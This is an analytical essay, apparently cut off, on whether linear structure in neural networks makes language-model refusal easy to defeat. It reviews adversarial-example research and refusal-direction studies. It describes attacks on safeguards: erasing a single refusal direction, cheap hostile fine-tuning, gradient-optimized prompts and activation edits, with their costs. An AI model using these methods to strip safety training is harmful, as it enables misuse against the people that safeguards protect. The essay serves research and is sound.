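# Does linear structure make the safety features of language models easy targets for attackers?

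## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies that build chatbots from these models also train them to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a bomb. The trained models refuse most harmful requests that are stated plainly, but people get around this by wording prompts in special ways, training the model a little further, or editing its internals.

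One proposed explanation is that much of what neural networks do is linear, meaning that effects grow in proportion to their causes and add up. Two findings suggest this. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that image classifiers fail on adversarial examples because the classifiers behave linearly. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that 13 chat models largely stopped refusing once the researchers erased one direction from each model's internal activity. The two papers use "linear" in different senses, so the second result is not necessarily a new case of the first.

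### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

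Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this process as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Each part of a layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any point, the stream is only the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each addition stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. An activation has a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets (2026) examined in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

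An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one in that space. The component of an activation $x$ along the direction, written $\hat{r}^\top x$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1) has the component 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. A large component along it means that the model, at the layer the activation comes from, represents the input as strongly involving fur.

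Researchers look at directions in the residual stream rather than single entries of the vector because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, no single entry has special standing. If the whole residual stream were rotated, together with every matrix that takes from it or adds to it, the model would behave exactly as before.

### How developers train refusal in

A language model is first trained on large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue text, harmful or not. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the untuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a set of harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. Models learn to refuse later, through fine-tuning, or further training on selected data.

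The simplest method is to train the model to imitate example answers. Developers mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its weights, the billions of numbers that define it) until those answers become likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that refusal pairs need to make up only about 5% of the data for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

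Nguyen and colleagues compared imitation with two other methods. One adds written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. The other, preference optimization, shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. On Llama, the rate of harmful answers fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with imitation, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% with preference optimization. All three methods also made Llama refuse more harmless prompts that sound dangerous, raising the refusal rate from 6% to between 34% and 60%. The methods changed the models' internals in different ways, so a finding about how refusal works in one model may not hold for a model trained differently.

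Developers also now aim for behaviours other than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something else. An account of refusal as a yes-or-no switch fits the older kind of training better than this one.

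### Three things called linear

Goodfellow and colleagues were writing about a network's response to its input. Local linearity means that near a given input $x$, the output $f$ changes almost in proportion to a small change $\eta$:

$$f(x+\eta) \approx f(x) + g^\top \eta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input number. Curvature, the rate at which those slopes themselves change, measures the departure from this rule.

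Arditi and colleagues were writing about how models store features. A feature is linearly represented if its strength is the activation's component along some direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store features this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that all features are stored this way, has known counterexamples, while the weak version, that some are, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test data.

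Their best illustration comes from a small model that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. They tried to recover the state of the board from the model's activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that use only weighted sums. Probes that labeled pieces as black or white were right 62–75% of the time, while probes that labeled them as "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time. The activations encoded the board all along, but the encoding was linear only when the pieces were described as "mine" and "yours".

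Lee and colleagues also distinguish between showing that a feature can be read from the activations and showing that the model uses it. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the activation and seeing the output change as a result. The claim about refusal is that the model uses the feature, so it needs this stronger evidence.

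The remaining sense concerns weights. A model with eight billion parameters is a point in a space of eight billion dimensions, and fine-tuning moves the point. If safety depends on only a few directions of that movement, a small, well-aimed move could undo it. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal with a rank-one edit, a change to a weight matrix that is fully specified by two vectors. But the edit is mathematically equivalent to erasing the refusal direction from the activations, so it is weaker evidence about weights than it looks. It also doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning works through few directions.

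A toy model shows how these properties come apart. Let its activation be just two numbers, $a$ and $b$.

- Suppose it refuses whenever $a$ is greater than 1. The decision depends on one direction, and setting $a$ to zero ends all refusals. But the response is not proportional to anything: it is flat, jumps at 1, and is flat again.
- Suppose instead that its tendency to refuse is $a^2 + b^2$. Near any given point this changes almost in proportion to small changes in $a$ and $b$, so the model is locally linear. No single direction carries the refusal, though, and after someone sets $a$ to zero, a large $b$ still triggers it.
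- Now raise all the weights of a layer by 1%. This is a move along one direction in weight space, and it shifts each activation in whatever direction the layer's output happened to point.

The formula $a^2 + b^2$ also shows that "low-dimensional" does not mean "linear", because it needs only two dimensions but is curved. Real models may contain something similar. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle fits in a plane, but the days on it are not different amounts of a single quantity. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the continuous circle and describes the days as spokes, but seven spokes pointing different ways would still need more than one direction.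 Likewise, a finding that five directions together control refusal would not show whether refusal varies linearly or in a curved way among them.

### The argument, step by step

With the terms separated, the case for blaming linearity runs as follows.

1. Near a given input, a neural network's output changes almost in proportion to changes in the input.
2. Where that holds, many small changes aimed at the same result add up to a large one.
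3. A language model's refusal of harmful requests lies along one direction or a few.
4. A few directions are cheap to find and cheap to remove.
5. So the safeguards of language models are cheap to defeat.

Premises 1 and 2 use local linearity, premise 3 uses linear representation, and nothing in the list connects them. If refusal lies along one direction and removing that direction takes little effort, then refusal is easy to remove, however the network responds to small changes in its input. The 2014 explanation belongs in the argument only if it adds something further, for example by explaining why a change along one direction carries through the later layers to the model's answer without fading or being overridden.

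An attacker who edits activations is also less constrained than one who alters an image. An adversarial image must look unchanged to a person, so each pixel can change only slightly, and the attack depends on thousands of these changes adding up. An edit to activations can be any size, as long as the model still works afterwards.

Premise 3 has to be restricted to harmful requests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction was enough to control the refusals that come from safety training, but five were not enough to control refusal reliably in general contexts. Premise 4 rests on the idea, stated in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that if a single direction encodes a feature, that direction provides a direct way to control it. Whether using it damages the model's other abilities has to be measured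 in each case.

The conclusion is broader than the premises, which concern refusal. Refusal training is one of several safeguards. Developers who keep their models on their own servers also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts, an approach that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence-in-depth. The premises don't apply to a filter that runs as separate software.

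### Who can use which step

What an attacker can do with linear structure depends on their access to the model. The most limited access is by prompt alone, which is what an ordinary chatbot user has. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes such attackers as sending prompts and observing the replies. Some write the prompts by hand, and others have a second language model revise them. They see no gradients or activations, so premise 4 doesn't help them. Their prompts may still lower the activation's component along the refusal direction, even if they don't know the direction exists. Premises 1 and 2 apply only loosely, because an attacker can replace a word but can't change it by one percent. An attacker can also use gradients from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, to search automatically for an optimized prompt, and then try that prompt on a closed model.

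A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more access. The customer supplies training data, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model without seeing its weights. The customer cannot choose a direction to remove, but training may remove one anyway if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through such a service. The developer can still inspect the data and withdraw the altered model.

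Full access to the weights makes every step possible, including the direct removal in premise 4. It also makes the other safeguards optional, because whoever runs the model decides whether to run a filter beside it. Nobody can recall a model once it has been released as a downloadable file (Combating Terrorism Center, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). Labunets adds that insiders, thieves and other sufficiently capable adversaries can obtain the weights of closed models too. Downloadable models lag the best closed models by only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and by 6 to 12 months according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

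### What "cheap" means

An attack has at least four prices, and they need not move together.

Data means the number and kind of examples the attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Arditi and colleagues needed no examples of harmful answers.

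Computation is the easiest resource to price. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Some newer models withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues note that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Skill is harder to measure, and one skilled person can do the work for many others. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. People who download one of these models don't need to know anything about directions or training.

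Lost capability is the damage that the attack does to the model's other abilities. A model that complies with everything but can no longer reason is of little use to anyone planning harm. Removing a direction looks most attractive by this measure, since Arditi and colleagues found that it had minimal effects on other abilities.

Fine-tuning limits how much linear structure can explain. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so an attacker who holds the weights doesn't need a refusal direction. If a developer managed to train a model without one, that attacker could fine-tune it instead, so defeating the safeguard would take no more effort than fine-tuning. For attackers with the weights, then, linear structure can affect how hard an attack is more than whether it is possible. An attacker who has only prompts cannot retrain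 the model, so linear structure might still determine whether that attack works at all.

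## Does locally linear behaviour cause adversarial examples?

The first two premises come from research on image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that simpler classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs, have adversarial examples too. This counted against a common guess from before 2014, that deep networks fail on slightly altered images because the networks are extremely nonlinear, with wrong answers in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of possible images.

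### How small changes add up

A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, $w^\top x$. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$. A change $\eta$ raises the score by $w^\top \eta$, the sum of the products $w_i \eta_i$. Each product is largest when $\eta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best attack and its effect are therefore

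$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however large the image is, while the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has $n = 784$ pixels with values from 0 to 1. If the average weight size is $m = 0.05$ and each pixel changes by $\epsilon = 0.1$, one pixel moves the score by only 0.005 on average. When all the changes push the score in the same direction, together they move it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If each change has a random sign instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical total is then $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when all the weights have the same size, which is 0.1 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.14.

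The aimed change has 28 times the effect of a random change of the same size. This ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so it is about 388 for a colour photograph of 150,528 numbers, a common input size for image classifiers. This explains how a classifier can be robust to random noise but fail on an aimed change that is no larger.

A shift of 3.92 changes the answer only if the right answer was ahead by less than that, so it overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 20. The formula $\epsilon m n$ does not include the lead, and the main theoretical objection to the linear explanation starts from this omission.

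### From a weighted sum to a deep network

If a deep network is locally linear, it behaves like a single weighted sum near a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the argument to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which is high when a network gives a wrong answer. Under the linear approximation, a change $\eta$ raises the loss by $g^\top \eta$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss. This is a weighted sum with $g$ in place of $w$, so the best attack under the approximation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which requires only one gradient calculation. If the loss curved sharply within the permitted range, the approximation would be poor and the attack should often fail, so its success rate is a rough test of linearity.

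They had reason to expect success because designers make networks easier to train by building them from nearly linear parts. One popular part, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Most of their numbers come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They let every pixel change by 0.25. People can see this change but can still read the digits.

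| Classifier | Error on attacked digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (a single layer of weighted sums) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (deep, made of linear pieces) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained with random noise on the pixels | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained on adversarial examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network (responds only near particular points) | 55.4% | 1.2% |

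Larger networks were fragile too. GoogLeNet, a strong photograph classifier of the time, gave a different answer when pixel values changed by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Training with random noise barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic, because noise almost never lines up with the gradient, so training rarely includes a damaging case. Training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, helped a great deal. The RBF network made many mistakes but had almost no confidence in them, which fits the idea that linear parts cause confident answers far from the training data.

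Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the class scores as they moved an image along the attack direction. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range rather than only in tiny pockets. The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. If networks trained on similar data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its weak directions and make the same errors. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misread an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

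From this they conjectured that ease of training conflicts with robustness, or resistance to adversarial examples. They tried to train deep networks with quadratic units, but every network that was nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted even its training data badly. If the conjecture held, robust networks would have to be less linear, and training them would require better methods than existed in 2014.

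These experiments show that the networks were linear enough for one gradient to lead to a mistake, but not that the linearity caused the mistake or that a less linear network would be safer. Testing this requires linear classifiers that are hard to fool or robust networks whose linearity has been measured, and later researchers found both.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised the theoretical objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They noted that the effect of an attack grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score $w^\top x$ if the new pixels and weights resemble the old ones, so the ratio between the two stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at both sizes. Both classifiers had an error rate of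 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a typical change of roughly 0.16 per pixel.

Enlarging the images is a lenient test, because an interpolated pixel mostly repeats its neighbours and gives an attacker no new pattern to exploit. But it does show that a large number of inputs alone doesn't make a classifier fragile.

Their next example is a linear classifier with thousands of inputs and no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity is not enough to cause them either. They trained it on images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If those weights are 1, a black right half scores 0, a white one scores 5,000, and the boundary lies at 2,500. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the score by up to 500, far more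 than the 3.92 in the digit example, but the predicted class stays the same. To change it, an attacker has to lighten the black half past mid-grey, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class.

On this account, a linear classifier is fragile when its boundary passes close to the data. Suppose each input has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses only the first number is always right, and an attacker has to change that number by 1 to reach the boundary. A classifier that adds 100 times the second number to the first is also always right, since the extra term never exceeds 0.1. But an attacker can reach its boundary by changing the second number by about 0.01. Both classifiers are linear and equally accurate on real data, but the second can be fooled by a change about a hundred times smaller.

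Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. The boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, so the tilt barely reduces accuracy. In one calculation, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. If the two classes differ along the other direction, the same tilt brings the average image about six times closer to the boundary.

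They also trained two linear classifiers on the same data, one hard to fool and one easy to fool. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise, which a classifier can only sort correctly by memorizing it. The classifier trained with regularization, a penalty that discourages memorizing, deviated by about 3 degrees from the line joining the two class averages and was hard to fool. The one trained without regularization fitted all the noise images, deviated by about 87 degrees, and could be fooled by changes that people could barely see. Since both classifiers were linear, linearity cannot explain why one was so much easier to fool.

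They then suggested that overfitting causes the same problem in deep networks. This was only a hypothesis, because they tested only linear classifiers.

### Is the path to an adversarial example straight?

For deep networks, one can check the linear approximation directly. A ReLU network consists of many flat pieces joined at creases. Its output is exactly linear within a piece, and the slope changes at a crease. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a way to find every crease along a straight line between two images. The paper compared the line from an image to its adversarial version with a line of the same length in a random direction.

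The attack lines crossed many pieces, usually more than the random lines did. For ordinary networks on one set of images, the attack lines had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random lines, although the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the images. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

They also conceded that the explanation doesn't need such a strong assumption. A linear approximation can work across many small pieces if the slope stays roughly the same from one to the next. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the attack line, and found an average discrepancy of more than 250%. This is strong evidence against treating the network as linear over this distance, but weaker evidence against the reasoning behind the attack. A gradient has an entry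 for every pixel, and the attack's success depends only on the gradient's component along the attack line. The rest of the gradient can change a great deal while the loss keeps rising along that line, which is what Goodfellow and colleagues saw in their plots.

Comparing attacks is a simpler check. If the loss were exactly linear within the permitted range, the single-step attack would be the best possible, and recalculating the gradient after each of many smaller steps wouldn't help. In practice it helps a lot. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network still classified 43% of the images correctly after a single-step attack, but none after a repeated-step attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel. The linear approximation therefore found many of the errors but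 missed a large share.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a network switches from one answer to another. They searched for the smallest change to a CIFAR-10 image that altered the answer, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In an ordinary network, even the change in the fiftieth direction was not noticeable to the eye. The boundary also stayed close in most of the random mixtures of these directions that they tried.

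This supports half of the picture from 2014. Adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions near ordinary images, and the older idea that they sit in isolated pockets looks wrong. The other half, that flatness causes the weakness, has less support. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was more curved within the directions that attacks use than within random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter. If flatness caused the weakness, one would expect the boundary to be flatter within the attack directions, and adversarial training to make it more curved.

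### Why are networks so sensitive?

If linearity does not produce the sensitive directions, one well-supported explanation is that models learn them because they help predict the labels in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function $f(x)$ that turns an image into a number. With class labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ over the data is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but a small change can make it disagree with the label.

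In their central experiment, they took CIFAR-10 images, assigned each a new class, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network would predict that class, and changed its label to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat". To a person, the altered images just look mislabeled. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

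When the new classes were random, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so what a person could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about what cats and dogs look like to a network. This counts against overfitting as the whole explanation, because a quirk of one network's training data would not have helped a second network classify new photographs.

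Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images then made a network considerably resistant to attack, with no change to its design.

These results fit well with boundary tilting. A faint pattern that predicts the class helps only if the network gives it a large weight, and that weight lets a small change to the input cause a misclassification. Training optimizes for accuracy and does not penalize the use of such patterns.

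Non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues said that other causes might exist alongside them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses a measure based on a group of networks to separate the adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from the rest, which it labels "adversarial bugs". It also reports that supposedly robust datasets still contain non-robust features, so the rebuilding experiment separated the two kinds of feature less completely than it first appeared.

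*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a rival account that emphasises how much of the image space each class occupies. It measured the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and in an ordinary network the region for each class extended in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. Most of the region looks like noise to people. When a region extends in nearly every dimension, any image is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, and in the most robust ones the regions had about 250 dimensions.

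This is a correlation across networks that differ in many ways, and a high dimension does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Any linear classifier with two classes assigns half of the space to each, so both regions have full dimension, yet Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier, which is linear, has no adversarial examples. The number of dimensions is probably related to how close the boundary is in practice, but an attacker still needs the boundary to be close.

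The cause of adversarial examples is still debated. Gorton and Lewis (2025) saw no consensus on the mechanism and proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that overlapping feature directions are a major cause. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that such overlap is enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings.

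### Robust networks are more linear

The most direct evidence against blaming linearity comes from networks that resist attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss $\ell$ departs from its linear approximation within the permitted range of changes:

$$\gamma = \max_{\delta}\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top g\right|.$$

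A value of zero means that the loss is exactly linear there. From this definition they derived a limit on the damage that any permitted change $\delta$ can do:

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top g| + \gamma.$$

An attacker can exploit a steep slope (the first term) or curvature (the second). The 2014 argument concerns only the slope. A nearly flat linear loss is safe, but a loss with a gentle slope at the image can still be dangerous if it bends upward nearby.

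Qin and colleagues then varied the number of attack steps used in adversarial training. When they trained networks against weak attacks of one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10. With four or more steps it fell to around 0.1, so stronger training made the loss about a hundred times closer to linear.

The networks with weak training illustrate gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients misleading to an attacker but leaves the network easy to fool. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks and found that it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so an attacker who took one full-sized step landed past the peak. One network trained on single-step attacks classified 71% of clean images correctly and 88.5% of images after a single-step attack. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is suspicious, and a repeated-step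 attack reduced this network's accuracy to 0%.

That result is a reason for some caution about the maxout network's 17.9% error rate after adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues measured with the same kind of single-step attack they had used in training. Training of this kind sometimes produces real robustness. In one of Gomes's runs, with smaller changes to the inputs during training, the network kept 26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding and standard set of test attacks, but in another run with the same settings it kept 0%.

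Penalizing nonlinearity directly also makes networks more robust. Qin and colleagues added $\gamma$ and the size of the slope term to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy fell from 54.2% under a weak attack to 51.1% under a very strong one, while a comparable adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.8%. Penalizing $\gamma$ alone also worked, though on some data it worked less well than penalizing both.

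Discouraging curvature also removes steep slopes, because a loss cannot go below zero and, after training, is already near zero on most training images. A steep straight line through the loss at one of these images would become negative on one side, so a loss that has to be straight there also has to be nearly flat.

This also means that measuring the linearity of the loss is partly measuring robustness. The loss stays low while the right answer has a large lead and climbs once that lead is gone, so it bends where an attack starts to succeed. But measurements that don't depend on the loss also support the result. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in robust networks, and Paiton and colleagues found flatter decision boundaries.

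Goodfellow and colleagues were therefore right that a robust network cannot be linear everywhere. A robust network has to be nearly constant around each image and still give different answers for different images, and a function with the same slope everywhere cannot do both. Their expectation that this would come from curved units has not held up. Adversarial training achieves it with standard components, though it makes training several times slower and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

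If steepness causes adversarial examples, reducing it should help even without training on attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested this in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They summed the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the quantity $mn$ in the formula for linear classifiers. For the image classifier Swin-B, this sum averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training.

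They then trained the same kind of model on unaltered photographs only, with a penalty on this sum. Under AutoAttack, it classified 51.6% of the images correctly, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on clean images was 77.8%, down from 84.2%. The penalty failed on a network built from ReLUs but worked once they replaced the ReLUs with smooth units. Qin and colleagues' inequality may explain this, since it implies that a small slope at the image protects it only if the slope does not change abruptly nearby.

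The linear explanation survives as a claim about sensitivity. A network has adversarial examples when many small changes, aimed in some direction, can together move its output by more than the right answer's lead. The sum $\epsilon m n$ estimates that movement well where the network is close to linear, but the danger depends on how large the sum is relative to the lead. Linearity mainly helps the attacker find the direction. One gradient calculation is enough on a nearly linear network, whereas Gomes's masked networks withstood a one-step attack but not a 25-step attack. Their curvature made the attack require more computation but did not remove the weakness.

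In the argument about language models, premise 1 should therefore be that the output is highly sensitive in some direction, whether or not the response is linear. Local linearity then belongs with premise 4, as one reason why such a direction may take little compute to find.

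## Does the argument carry over to a language model's internal activity?

The evidence for highly sensitive directions comes from image classifiers, where an attacker can take many tiny steps. An attacker can't take such steps in a prompt, because each token comes from a fixed list, which has more than 128,000 entries in Llama 3.

Tiny steps are possible inside the model because it turns tokens into vectors, whose numbers can take any value. An attacker with the weights can change those numbers by any amount, however small. Ordinary chatbot users cannot, but *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) points out two partial exceptions. Some models convert an uploaded image into activations and place them among those of the text, and some models that look up documents insert the documents in the same way. Whoever controls the image or the documents may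 then influence activations without choosing tokens.

An edit to activations can be any size, so an experiment can test either how much an edit of unlimited size can control or whether a small edit is enough. Fort tested edits of unlimited size.

### How much text one activation controls

Fort used small open-weight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each trial started with a random string of tokens as the prompt and another random string as the target. Fort then searched for a change to the activations of the first few prompt tokens that would make the model continue with exactly the target. Random strings are hard targets because a language model would almost never produce them unprompted.

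For each model, Fort estimated the target length $t_{\max}$ at which half of the searches succeeded. It grew in proportion to $a$, the number of tokens whose activations Fort changed:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can determine. It was about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. Changing only a random half of the entries in each activation halved that number, and so did requiring the same change to produce a different target after each of two prompts.

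Fort compared models by counting how many bits an attacker must control for each bit of output. In Pythia-70M, an activation has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. By changing one activation, an attacker could determine about 24 tokens of output. Choosing one token from a list of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so the output amounts to about 378 bits. The attacker therefore needed about 22 bits of control for each bit of output.

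| Model | Numbers per activation | Output tokens dictated by one token's activations | Bits of control per bit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 (Microsoft) | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 (Microsoft) | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |

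In Pythia-70M, placing 100 random tokens between the changed activations and the output made no visible difference to how much of the output an attacker could control. With 2,000 tokens in between, changing one token's activations could still determine about 8 output tokens.

Fort then attacked the same model by replacing whole tokens in the prompt. Controlling one output token took about 8 replaced tokens, roughly 200 times the 1/24 of one token's activations needed in the activation attack. But replacing tokens was more efficient per bit, requiring about 8 bits of control for each bit of output, compared with 22 for activations. The prompt was harder to attack because each token gives an attacker so few bits to choose, not because the model was less responsive to changes in its prompt.

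### Is a mismatch of dimensions the cause?

Fort takes these results as support for the hypothesis that adversarial examples come from a mismatch between the dimensions of a model's input and output. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into one of ten classes. With so few classes in such a large space, the regions of different classes border each other in many places, so an input is usually close to a region where the classifier gives a wrong answer. When the target text is long, there are more possible outputs than the attacker can select among with the dimensions they control, and the attack fails. If the hypothesis is right, the length at which attacks start to fail should grow in proportion to the number of dimensions the attacker controls, and Fort found that it does.

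Part of this result is unavoidable. An attacker who controls $N$ bits can select among at most $2^N$ outputs, so every model has a ceiling that rises with $N$. Surprisingly, small models came within a factor of 15 to 50 of that ceiling.

The experiments are weaker evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense, which are slight changes, because Fort set no limit on the size of the changes and left limited ones to future work. The results show that an activation producing the target exists, but it may be far from the original one. The proportional law is also not evidence for local linearity or linear representation, because a machine that used its input to look up an answer in a table could follow the same law, even though its response to small changes would not be linear.

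Fort's result also differs from the claim about refusal, which is that one particular direction matters. When Fort changed just some of the entries, a random selection worked, and only the number of entries mattered.

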